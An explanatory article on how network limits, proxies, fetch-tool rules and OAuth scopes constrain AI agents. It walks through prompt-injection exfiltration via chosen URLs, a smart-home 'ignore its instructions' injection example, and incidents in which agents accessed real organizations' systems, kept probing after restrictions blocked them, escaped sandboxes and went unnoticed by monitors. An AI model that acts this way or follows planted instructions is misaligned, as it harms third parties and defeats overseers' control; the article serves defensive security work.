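The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, assesses the company's newer check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023, but Rehberger later found ways around it and discovered that the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it. He considers the newer check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but he doesn't regard the problem as solved. An agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of which public addresses to visit, a limit that OpenAI's paper acknowledges.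 He also worries, reasonably given the earlier gap in the apps, that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features.

Chrome's check that addresses written by the model are known and public follows the same principle. But a browser agent can send data without writing an address. If it types Kim's details into a search box, the page's own code puts them into an address. Chrome relies on other controls there, including Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites the agent may use. When a page moves to a new origin by itself, Parker explains, a separate model judges whether that origin is relevant to the task, but that judgment is less certain than a lookup in an index.

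### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

The leak that remains has a mathematical limit. Suppose that an agent may fetch any one of N addresses, and that an attacker can see which one it picks. To reveal one of M possible secrets in a single request, the agent needs a different address for each secret, so M can't be larger than N. Information theory measures this in bits, where b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities. One request therefore conveys at most

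```
log2 N bits
```

and k requests, each with a free choice among the N addresses, convey at most k × log2 N bits. A million addresses allow about 20 bits a request, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request, at most | One request could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The answer to a yes-or-no question |
| 32 | 5 | One letter of the alphabet |
| 1,024 | 10 | A birthday without the year |
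| 1,048,576 | 20 | A six-digit security code |

If an agent can freely write 200 characters of an address and has 64 symbols to choose from, each character conveys 6 bits and the whole address conveys 1,200. Restricting the agent to a million existing addresses cuts the possible leak to about 20 bits per request, a factor of about 60. This makes stealing a document slow and conspicuous, but it does little to protect short secrets, such as whether somebody is pregnant or which of two companies a client plans to buy.

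The attacker usually gets less information than the limit. N should include only addresses whose visits the attacker can observe, and most addresses in a public index belong to other people. The manipulated agent also has to encode the secret correctly. But the formula counts only the choice of address, so an agent that can also choose whether or when to send a request can convey slightly more.

Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a few minutes or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. The second measure limits leaks more in longer sessions. With 32 addresses, ten unrestricted requests can convey 50 bits, and ten requests without repeats can still convey almost 48. But without repeats, the attacker runs out of addresses after 32 requests and can send at most 118 bits, while unrestricted requests have no upper limit. Capping the number of requests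 is simpler and works for any number of addresses. Five requests among a million addresses can convey at most about 100 bits.

### Fetching only addresses from the conversation

As of June 2026, Anthropic's web fetch tool let its model, Claude, fetch an address only if that address had already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result. If a hostile page told Claude to add a person's home town to the end of an address and open it, the request would fail because the finished address had not appeared before.

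Anthropic warned that some risk remained. It advised developers concerned about leaks to turn the tool off, limit which domains it could access or cap the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default.

An agent can leak data through the links it follows in fetched pages. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack by Ayush Paul on the Claude chat product. Paul's website offered the agent a series of links, and the agent's many small choices among them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The agent's fetch tool permitted every address because each had appeared on a page it had already fetched. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

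That fix may not apply everywhere. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's developer documentation, still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses by default. This could refer only to the address of the fetched page itself, or it could mean that developers' applications follow a looser rule than the chat product. Either way, developers can use a newer setting, `url_sources`, to accept addresses from search results and exclude those from fetched pages.

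The setting also deals with a gap that Anthropic describes in the same documentation. If Claude writes an address into code and the code prints it, the address comes back as a tool result and counts as having appeared in the conversation. An error message that repeats Claude's text can have the same effect. These results are permitted by default, so the developer has to exclude them, either by listing the tools to exclude or by listing the only tools to accept. Listing the accepted tools is safer because a tool added later stays excluded until someone approves it.

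The tool also refuses web addresses longer than 250 characters, and those that appear to contain a password or an access key unless the user or developer supplied that credential. The second restriction covers only a small part of what an attacker might want, because private information such as a home address or a medical detail doesn't look like a password.

Limits on what an agent fetches also don't cover links that it only writes. If the agent puts a link containing private data into a chat message, the chat service may fetch the address to create a preview. PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message through chat apps, was exposed to this by default on Telegram. Telegram's preview feature makes the request, so it doesn't pass through any check inside the agent's fetch tool.

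### Cached search and Lockdown Mode

An agent that reads a stored copy of a page doesn't contact the website, so the site's owner can't learn anything about the user from the site's logs. Cached search works this way, and as of May 2026 it was still OpenAI's default for Codex on a user's machine.

OpenAI recommends cached search mainly because it reduces exposure to hostile text on live pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat cached results as untrusted. A crawler can copy a planted instruction along with the rest of a page.

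Caching alone doesn't guarantee any of this. Anthropic's fetch tool also uses stored copies of pages by default, but it does this to save time, and it retrieves a page from the site if it has no copy. Whether a cache prevents leaks therefore depends on what happens when a page isn't in it.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode extends the idea to much of ChatGPT. Browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so it sends no live requests outside the network that OpenAI controls. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the mode in February as an optional setting for people at particular risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI first offered it to organizations and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

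According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, the mode had these effects as of December 2026:

- It turns off Deep Research and agent mode.
- It stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web and may stop it from displaying images in ordinary answers.
- It stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
- It prevents users from giving network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

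These restrictions are fixed, so a manipulated model can't bypass them, but they also rule out most errands. An agent in Lockdown Mode couldn't check which Lisbon hotels have rooms tonight, let alone book one. The mode suits someone who wants to discuss a confidential contract and can accept slightly old web pages.

The mode still has several gaps. An instruction planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and a user can turn it off for a single chat. For personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps where they conflict with its protections, but in company-managed workspaces the administrator chooses the apps.

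OpenAI's advice to those administrators to consider who could see the result of an action is useful beyond its own product. Editing a document that only trusted colleagues can open is less likely to leak data than adding a comment that an outsider might read, even though both are write actions. Reading from a trusted app carries even less risk of leaking data directly, but it supplies the private data that an attacker would want to send out another way.

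Willison (2026), who is usually hard to please on this subject, wrote in a June comment on the help page that the mode looked "really good". His approval makes sense because the mode removes one of the three conditions for data theft instead of trying to recognize attacks. OpenAI does not promise that no data can escape, and it names connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks.

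### Links that change something

Reading can also change a website, because a developer can put "delete this page" behind an ordinary link. Any person or program that opens the link deletes the page, even if by accident.

In 2005, Google Web Accelerator made browsing feel faster by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a blog post by the software company 37signals, reported that pages were disappearing from Backpack, the company's online organizer. 37signals traced the problem to the accelerator, which was also fetching the "delete" links.

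The usual "Are you sure?" message didn't help because it was a script that ran only when a person clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address directly. The accelerator also worked inside the user's browser, so requiring users to log in offered no protection. In the comments, one reader reported that it had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another couldn't use webmail because it kept fetching the link to sign out.

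There is little evidence of how often this happened. 37signals mentioned only a few users. Some commenters couldn't reproduce the problem, and one suspected that the accelerator was showing people the wrong stored pages. But the underlying fault was fairly common. In *Google Web Accelerator*, a post to a mailing list for WordPress developers, ifelse (2005) wrote that several GET requests in the blogging software had side effects such as deleting posts.

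People disagreed about who was at fault. In an October post to the same list, *Google Web Accelerator*, Deaton (2005) quoted Google's position that the program fetched only links that should have no side effects under the HTTP standard. By then it also skipped encrypted pages and addresses containing a question mark. The web developer Henri Sivonen (2005) also blamed the websites, arguing that any application that used GET for unsafe operations was broken. In reply to similar criticism, David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals said that the standard only discouraged using GET this way, and that developers had long been able to assume that no automatic program would get past a login.

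Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first sided with Hansson but changed his mind the same day. Readers had convinced him that these links were dangerous even without the accelerator, since a malicious page can make a logged-in user's browser open them. He added that switching to POST doesn't stop that attack. The developers who blamed the websites had the better argument about design, but that doesn't help much when setting up an agent, because its user can't inspect or repair every site it will visit.

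AI agents resemble the accelerator in some ways. A browser agent works with the user's logins, and a simple fetch tool doesn't run a page's confirmation script. Unlike the accelerator, an agent chooses its links, which should make accidents rarer, but planted text can influence its choices. Google's precautions also wouldn't work well for agents. Nearly all websites are now encrypted, so an agent that skipped encrypted pages could read almost nothing.

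Fetch tools that aren't logged in can't use most delete links, because the server doesn't recognize the user. Links in emails to unsubscribe, confirm an account or cancel a reservation are more dangerous, because they often contain a long code that identifies the user and so work for anyone who opens them. In step 7 of the hotel task, the agent reads the booking confirmation. If it follows a link in that email to check the cancellation terms, a badly designed site might cancel the booking instead of first showing a page with a button.

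Some protections against leaks handle such a link better than others. A private cancellation address shouldn't be in a public index, so OpenAI's rule would stop the automatic fetch. Anthropic's rule could permit the fetch because the address has appeared in a mail tool's result, unless the developer has excluded that tool or the code in the address looks like a credential. Cached search can't trigger the cancellation because it never contacts the hotel.

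Less dramatic side effects are harder to prevent. One commenter on the 37signals post had built systems in which opening a record for editing locked it for everyone else. An agent that opened a hundred records this way, even without submitting anything, could keep a whole office from working.

### What "read-only" guarantees

If a method filter enforces a read-only grant, the agent can't send requests with methods meant for making changes. This prevents most posting, buying and deleting on sites that follow the HTTP standard. However, the agent could still leak private data, and its GET requests could still change something on sites that misuse GET.

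Guaranteeing confidentiality takes more than read-only access. Either the agent must have no private data, or its requests must not reach anyone who shouldn't see that data. Limiting the agent to existing addresses nearly meets the second condition, but a small leak remains and grows with every request. To guarantee that nothing changes, the agent must not have the user's logins or access to private links that work without a login.

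The hotel task can meet these conditions fairly well if the user splits it into two sessions. The first finds a hotel, which requires the open web and a few harmless facts, such as the city and the dates. The second reads the confirmation and finds the colleague's address, which requires the mailbox and contacts but not the open web. If the sessions share only the hotel's name and the dates, a hostile review can't give an attacker access to the mailbox, and a hostile email can't make the agent open an attacker's page. If one session has to do everything, its grant for open-web reading should expire before the agent opens the first email.

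## How a network limit is enforced, and when it fails

A grant for open-web reading expires only if something starts refusing requests when the time is up. Kim can set a told limit by writing "stop browsing before you open my email" in the prompt, or an imposed limit by having the program that executes the agent's tool calls refuse web requests from that moment.

A limit stated in the prompt only influences what the model proposes, while one enforced by software applies whatever the model writes, as long as the software works and covers every route to the internet. Stating limits in the prompt is still useful, because an agent that knows a site is off limits won't waste steps on it. A prompt can also express rules that are hard to turn into a filter, such as "don't contact anyone about this".

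### Intended reach and actual reach

Intended reach is the set of requests that the person responsible wants the agent to be able to make. Actual reach is the set of requests that would get through if the agent tried them. If I is the intended reach and R the actual reach, a limit can be wrong in two ways:

```
excess    = R − I    (gets through but shouldn't)
shortfall = I − R    (should get through but doesn't)
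```

People quickly notice when an agent has too little network access, because its task stalls, but they can miss for months that it has more than it needs, because the extra access has no effect until the agent uses it. Limits therefore tend to loosen with ordinary use, since most complaints are about requests that failed.

Codex shows how easily an excess can arise. On a user's own machine, one setting gives commands network access and another turns on the proxy that applies the domain rules. OpenAI described these combinations as of May 2026:

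| Network access | Proxy | Actual reach of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any destination |
| On | On | Whatever the rules allow |

The proxy is off by default. A user who turns on network access and lists two permitted domains, but forgets to turn on the proxy, gets the behavior in the second row. As of July 2026, OpenAI noted that enabling network access in one of the newer permission profiles doesn't start the proxy by itself either.

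### Four places to enforce a limit

| Place | What it can inspect | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Nothing by force | Any request the model proposes anyway |
| Tool filter | The tool's name and arguments | A call before it runs | What a permitted script does once it is running |
| Proxy | Host and port, and the full request if it decrypts | Requests that break its rules | Traffic that takes another route |
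| Firewall or kernel | Numerical addresses, ports and protocols | Any connection out of the agent's environment | Misuse of a permitted connection |

A tool filter is the best place to check the recipient of the email to Kim's colleague, because the address is an argument of the call. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic would detect only a connection to the mail service. But if the agent runs a script called `book.py`, the tool filter can check only the command, while a proxy can check each connection the script opens.

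A proxy can check only the traffic that reaches it. Programs commonly get the proxy's address from settings such as `HTTP_PROXY`, but they can ignore those settings and connect directly. The operating system's kernel, which handles every connection, therefore has to block direct connections.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall that works this way for agents in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. As of February 2026, it ran the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own network rules. Kernel rules inside the container sent web traffic to a proxy regardless of a program's settings. Rules on the host machine dropped any outgoing traffic that bypassed the proxy, except name lookups to approved servers. Before the agent started, the container lost the ability to change its network rules.

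If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection instead of gaining an unfiltered one. The one exception GitHub accepts is that someone with full administrative control of the host could delete the outer rules. It reasons that such a person could already read the secrets and change the code.

GitHub's sample setup allows `github.com`, so a manipulated agent could publish private data there. GitHub's claim that an attacker would have to defeat every layer to get data out is therefore true only for sites that aren't on the list of allowed destinations.

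### Why a proxy must decrypt HTTPS

HTTPS is HTTP sent over an encrypted connection. To reach the hotel's site through a proxy, the agent's program first names the host and port:

```
CONNECT www.hotel.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy connects to that host and then copies encrypted data in both directions, an arrangement called a tunnel. The program sends its request through the tunnel, including the method, path, query, cookies and body. Apart from the amount and timing of the data, reading the cancellation terms and booking a room look the same to the proxy. Without decryption, a proxy can therefore enforce a list of hosts but can't tell GET from POST.

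To check the method, the proxy has to decrypt the request and encrypt it again:

1. The operator creates a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that prove a site's identity, and makes the agent's environment trust it.
2. When the agent's program asks for the hotel's site, the proxy presents its own certificate for that name.
3. The program accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it and checks it against the rules.
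4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

Attackers use the same technique to intercept traffic, in what is called a "man in the middle" attack. Even when used legitimately, it gives the proxy access to passwords and private pages in readable form, and it breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's key can impersonate websites to the agent.

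GitHub's workflow firewall leaves decryption off by default for such reasons. When a user turns it on, the firewall creates a new certificate authority for each session, valid for one day, and deletes the key afterwards. Only the agent's container trusts that authority, so a stolen key wouldn't work against the rest of the machine.

Codex's limited mode blocks any tunnel it can't decrypt, because the tunnel could contain a POST request. According to the guide to its proxy, *codex-network-proxy*, the mode also blocks SOCKS5, a proxy protocol that can relay connections without giving the proxy an HTTP request to inspect. An earlier version of the proxy blocked all HTTPS tunnels in this mode.

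The guide's sample configuration leaves decryption off. If a user copies it and switches to limited mode, almost no website will work, because nearly all use HTTPS. The agent then has less access than intended, which is safer than having more. But if the user responds by switching back to full mode, the agent can send a POST request to any listed site.

Decryption also lets Codex's proxy apply rules to particular paths and change a request's headers. In the guide's example, the proxy removes any login credential a command attached to a GitHub request and inserts its own. The command then doesn't need a credential, which leaves less for a manipulated agent to steal.

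The proxy's rules can't yet depend on a request's body, so they don't check submitted text for private data. Its audit records also leave out full addresses and queries. That protects the user's privacy, but an investigator can't tell from those records whether an address contained a secret.

### Redirects, private addresses and name lookups

Each redirect needs a new check because the client follows it by sending a new request. A proxy that handles every connection checks the new host automatically, but a fetch tool that follows redirects itself has to repeat the check at each step.

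Redirects can also affect writes. After a redirect with status code 307, the client repeats the request at the new address using the same method. A POST that the rules approved for the booking site could then deliver Kim's details to a different site. If the redirect changes only the path and stays on the same host, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic to detect it.

Private addresses need their own rule. The address 127.0.0.1 refers to the machine itself, and addresses beginning with 192.168 belong to home and office networks. Services at these addresses, such as a router's settings page or a test database, often give access to anyone who can connect. An agent on Kim's laptop may be able to reach services that outsiders can't.

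Codex's proxy blocks these addresses by default, even if a wildcard rule would otherwise allow them. A user who needs one can list its exact numerical address, or `localhost`, the usual name for the machine itself. The proxy also looks up every other permitted name and refuses it if it resolves to a private address. Without this check, an attacker could register an ordinary-looking name that leads to Kim's router.

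The lookup uses DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. The owner of a name controls the answer and can change it at any time. The proxy may look up a name, receive a public address and approve it. If the program looks up the name again when it connects, it may receive a private address instead. This attack is called DNS rebinding.

OpenAI calls its DNS check "best-effort" because it reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The proxy refuses names whose lookup fails or times out, but a complete fix would force the connection to use the exact address that passed the check. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to add a lower-level control. A firewall is suitable because it checks the IP address of the actual connection, regardless of what the name resolved to earlier.

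A lookup also sends the name to an outside server, so it is itself a small outgoing message. GitHub's workflow firewall permits lookups only through listed servers, which are Google's by default. Permitting lookups only for listed names would be stricter.

### Two phases in Codex cloud

Codex's cloud version runs a task in two phases. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access and any passwords or keys the user has stored as secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent is offline by default.

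This is much like splitting the hotel task into two sessions. The setup scripts need the network, but they run commands that somebody wrote in advance. The agent reads bug reports and other text that may contain a prompt injection, but by then it doesn't have the secrets. By default, it also can't send anything out, so a planted instruction to upload the project's code would fail.

OpenAI applies the domain and method limits only to the agent, not to setup. A malicious software package could therefore run its installation code without those limits while the secrets are still present. If a setup script has saved a copy of a secret to a file, removing the secret doesn't remove the copy.

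Such a file could also reach other people. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex keeps a cached copy of a prepared environment and that, for business customers, all users with access to the environment share that copy. Setup scripts should therefore use secrets without saving them to files.

The offline phase is also inconvenient if the agent needs another library partway through. The user can add the library to the setup script and start again, or allow the agent to reach a few domains. Allowing those domains puts the project's code at some risk, even though the secrets have been removed.

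### GitHub's firewall for Copilot

GitHub has a separate firewall for its coding agent, Copilot. As of July 2026, GitHub turns it on by default, along with a recommended list of sites for downloading software. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps a reviewer tell a missing library from a suspicious upload.

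GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that Copilot starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It also doesn't work outside the GitHub Actions environment, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

| Control | Covers | Leaves out |
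|---|---|---|
| Codex proxy on a user's machine | Commands and the programs they start | MCP servers, connected apps and the browser |
| Codex cloud limits | The agent phase | Setup scripts |
| Copilot firewall | Processes started through the command-line tool | MCP servers and setup steps |
| GitHub's workflow firewall | All network traffic from the agent's container | Local files, which the agent can read freely |

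The MCP gap matters most for an agent with many tools. If Copilot's firewall blocks a site but an MCP server can fetch it, the agent can still reach the site. GitHub's workflow firewall prevents this for MCP servers running inside the container by filtering all traffic that leaves the container. However, a tool hosted by another company could still make requests from that company's machines.

On 3 April, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced organization-wide controls. Administrators can force the firewall on or off, permit additional sites for every project, and stop individual projects from adding their own. By default, each project makes these choices, and its permitted sites are added to the organization's list, much as Codex combines its settings files. An administrator who wants a firm upper limit therefore has to lock the settings.

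### Testing the actual reach

Reading the settings shows the intended reach at best. To find the actual reach, somebody has to make requests from inside the agent's environment, preferably to a server they control. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command that runs a chosen command under its restrictions. For an agent that may only read from one listed site, a basic test would include these requests:

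- A GET to the listed site, which should succeed.
- A GET to an unlisted site, which should fail.
- A POST to the listed site, which should fail.
- A request to a listed address that redirects to an unlisted site, which should fail at the second step.
- A request to a private address, which should fail.

The tester should repeat the list through every tool that can reach the network, including MCP servers, and do so again whenever the settings change. Passing shows that the limit works on the routes tested, but there may be other routes that nobody thought to test.

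### The 2026 incidents

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a different kind of incident in its *Incident Report*. Agents had used access it had deliberately given them to take 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs.

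On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's network restrictions (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with one at OpenAI in July, when models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In October, *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had halted live internet access for internal evaluations after Claude exploited security flaws and submitted an unauthorized form.

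Four of these cases can be sorted by comparing the two kinds of reach:

| Case | Intended reach | Actual reach | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | No internet | Open internet | Configuration |
| OpenAI, July | No internet | Live internet after a breakout | A limit with an unknown flaw |
| AISI, disclosed in August | Open internet | Open internet | The choice of grant |
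| OpenAI, September | A stored copy of the web | Some live access through a gap | Configuration, and the agent's respect for the limit |

In Anthropic's case, no network limit was in force. The false statement in the prompt also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. One model continued its attack even after recognizing that the target was real, so misconfiguration explains how the models got access but not everything they did with it.

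AISI's agents didn't exceed a network limit either. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. A narrower grant would have been better, but allowing only software sites might not have been enough, because the most serious actions took place on GitHub, which is also an ordinary source of software. Blocking submissions to GitHub would probably have helped more than blocking other sites.

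OpenAI's September incident belongs in both categories. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. But the agent also kept looking for another way after the restrictions blocked its first direct attempts. OpenAI treats such behavior as misalignment, meaning that the model pursues its goal in ways its developer doesn't want. Training already penalized this behavior, so training penalties can't replace closing gaps in the restrictions.

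The task in that run was a web search, not a hacking exercise, which weakens the argument that only models told to break into things will test their limits. But one run isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

The published figures don't give a general rate of misbehavior. AISI attributes two of the actions to 1 of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 to 9 of 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution.

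Anthropic's incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of all the runs had an open connection, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model misuses one and can't be meaningfully compared with AISI's 10 in 122.

A statement in a prompt about network access is not evidence of what the agent can actually reach. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, and it now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

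Monitoring didn't make up for weak limits. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until July. AISI's agents acted for about three days before general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. At OpenAI, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt.

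More attention to containment didn't close every gap either. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the July incident had made work on containment more urgent, but the September incident still occurred. The company then added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that its models now practice on stored web pages. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the new restrictions, and some of the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found.

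OpenAI also said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). This doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that assess AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

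## Messages, logins and purchases made in a user's name

A firewall can keep an agent on the booking site, but what the agent can do there depends on whose account it uses. If it sends `GET /bookings` without a login, it probably gets a sign-in page. With Kim's session cookie, the same request returns Kim's reservations, and perhaps a home address and the last digits of a card. The login matters even more for a POST, because it lets the agent book a room by charging Kim's stored card, when it would otherwise have to supply card details.

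The login also determines who is responsible for the result. The hotel records Kim as the guest, and the colleague who gets the email sees Kim's name on it. Neither can easily tell that an agent did the work.

Agents get access to a user's accounts in two main ways. A connected app usually gets a token that allows certain operations on one service. An agent in the user's browser can use the cookies of every site where the user is signed in, and each cookie usually gives access to the whole account.

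### How a token limits an agent

Most large services issue these tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. In OAuth, a scope is a single named permission, such as "send email". The process goes roughly like this:

1. The application sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, along with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in and sees the list on a consent screen.
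3. If the user agrees, the service gives the application a token.
4. The application attaches the token to each request it makes.
5. The service looks up the token's scopes and refuses any request they don't cover.

The application never learns the user's password, and the user can cancel one application's token without affecting the others. *OAuth scopes for email explained*, a guide from the email software company Nylas, stresses that a read-only token can't send mail even if the application's code tries to. The mail service itself enforces this limit, so an agent can't get around it by finding another route to the internet, as it sometimes can with a proxy.

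### Gmail's scopes and an agent that sorts the inbox

Google publishes 14 scopes for Gmail in its developer documentation, which is undated. Six of them matter most here:

| Scope | Read mail | Send mail | Label, archive or trash mail | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Headers and labels only | no | no | no |
| `gmail.readonly` | yes | no | no | no |
| `gmail.send` | no | yes | no | no |
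| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | yes | no | no |
| `gmail.modify` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose Kim wants an agent to read each new message, label it "travel", "work" or "bills", and archive the newsletters. With the `gmail.readonly` scope, the agent can read the messages but can't file them. Adding `gmail.labels` lets it edit the list of labels but not move messages, according to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*. The agent therefore needs `gmail.modify`, which also lets it send email to anyone in Kim's name.

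Kim can't remove that excess by picking a different scope, because Google doesn't offer one that allows filing without sending. The excess was also easy to miss in an older programming reference, Google's *GmailScopes*, which described `gmail.modify` as "View and modify but not delete your email", with no mention of sending.

Kim also can't let an agent draft mail without letting it send, because `gmail.compose`, the scope for managing drafts, covers both. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires the full scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the traditional protocols for reading and sending mail. An agent that connects this way can permanently delete the whole mailbox, even if it only needs to read mail.

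If Kim only wants to know which messages are urgent, `gmail.readonly` is enough, because the agent can list them in the chat without changing the inbox. The narrower `gmail.metadata` scope hides the body of each message, which removes most of the private text and most of the room for a prompt injection, although a stranger can still put one in the subject line.

Google classes `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", a stricter category than the "sensitive" label it gives `gmail.send`, even though reading mail changes nothing. An application that stores restricted data on its servers must go through a security assessment. The stricter treatment of reading makes sense for privacy, because a mailbox holds years of messages from other people as well as the user's own.

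### The token limits the application, and the tools limit the model

When Kim consents, the application gets `gmail.modify` access, and its developer decides how much of that access to give the model. The developer can provide one tool that reads a message and another that applies a label, but none that sends mail, even though the token permits sending.

This works as long as the model can't reach the token by another route. If the agent can also run shell commands, and the application keeps its token in a file those commands can read, the agent can write its own request to Gmail and send any email. An agent with a shell should get the token with the fewest permissions available, or no token, with a separate program adding it to approved requests.

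In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for what the user asked. If text in an email leads the agent sorting Kim's inbox to forward a bank statement, that is privilege escalation, even though the token permits it.

One example is an agent in a smart home that can read messages left by visitors and open the front door. The owner asks it to read the latest messages, and one from a visitor tells it to ignore its instructions and open the door. This attack remained practical against a model specially trained to resist such text. Security researchers call this kind of program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

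Ji and colleagues also built a defense that labels each tool by hand and applies fixed rules to sequences of calls. In their own tests, it stopped every attack in the benchmarks. Their definition is harder to apply because it assumes that somebody knows in advance the smallest set of actions a task needs, which they concede is often not the case. A person could quickly list the actions needed to sort an inbox, but not those needed for an open-ended job like "sort out my trip".

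### When a scope is too coarse

An online shop might want an agent to refund customers up to €50 when a parcel arrives late. If its payment service has only one permission, `billing.write`, the agent could also refund €5,000 or cancel a customer's subscription, so the shop would have to add its own limits.

#### Rules on method and path

Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* (2026) describes Latchkey, a tool that checks an agent's requests against a file of rules before sending them with the user's credentials. In Imbue's example, a user wants an agent to research a topic and save the results in a note-taking program without touching the existing notes. The rules allow only POST requests to `/api/v1/memos` and block everything else, including requests to other sites, so the agent can add notes but can't read, change or delete any.

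The same approach fixes the gap in Gmail's scopes. Labelling a message and sending one are both POST requests, but they go to different paths, so a rule can allow labelling and block sending even though the token permits both. An injected instruction could still make the agent archive an important message, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't give an outsider anything.

Imbue recommends making the rules file read-only, but on most systems a program running under the user's own account can make it writable again. Imbue acknowledges that the rules are meant to prevent accidents. It advises anyone worried about a malicious agent to run it in an isolated environment and put Latchkey's gateway between the agent and the services. It also suggests that having an AI write the rules from the documentation is better than nothing, which is true if a person then reads them, since otherwise the agent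 may be writing its own permissions.

#### Limits on amount and recipient

For the shop, a path rule can separate refunds from cancellations, but it can't distinguish a €50 refund from a €5,000 one if the amount is in the request body. The simplest place to check the amount is the refund tool itself, which can reject anything above €50 and pay only to the card used for the original order.

A refund tool needs a limit per order and a total per day as well as a cap on each refund. With only the cap, an agent could issue 200 refunds of €50 and pay out €10,000 without breaking the rule. Similarly, an email tool should limit the number of messages as well as the permitted recipients.

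#### Short-lived tokens

Making a token expire after ten minutes protects against a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but much less against a manipulated agent, which can send an email or issue a refund within a second of getting the token. Applications also commonly hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential used to get new tokens without asking the user again. If the agent can read it, the ten-minute limit gives very little protection.

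#### Permissions with details

An extension to OAuth called rich authorization requests, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an application ask for something more specific than a named scope. The request carries structured details. For the Lisbon booking, they might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
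  "creditorName": "Hotel Example Lisbon"
}]
```

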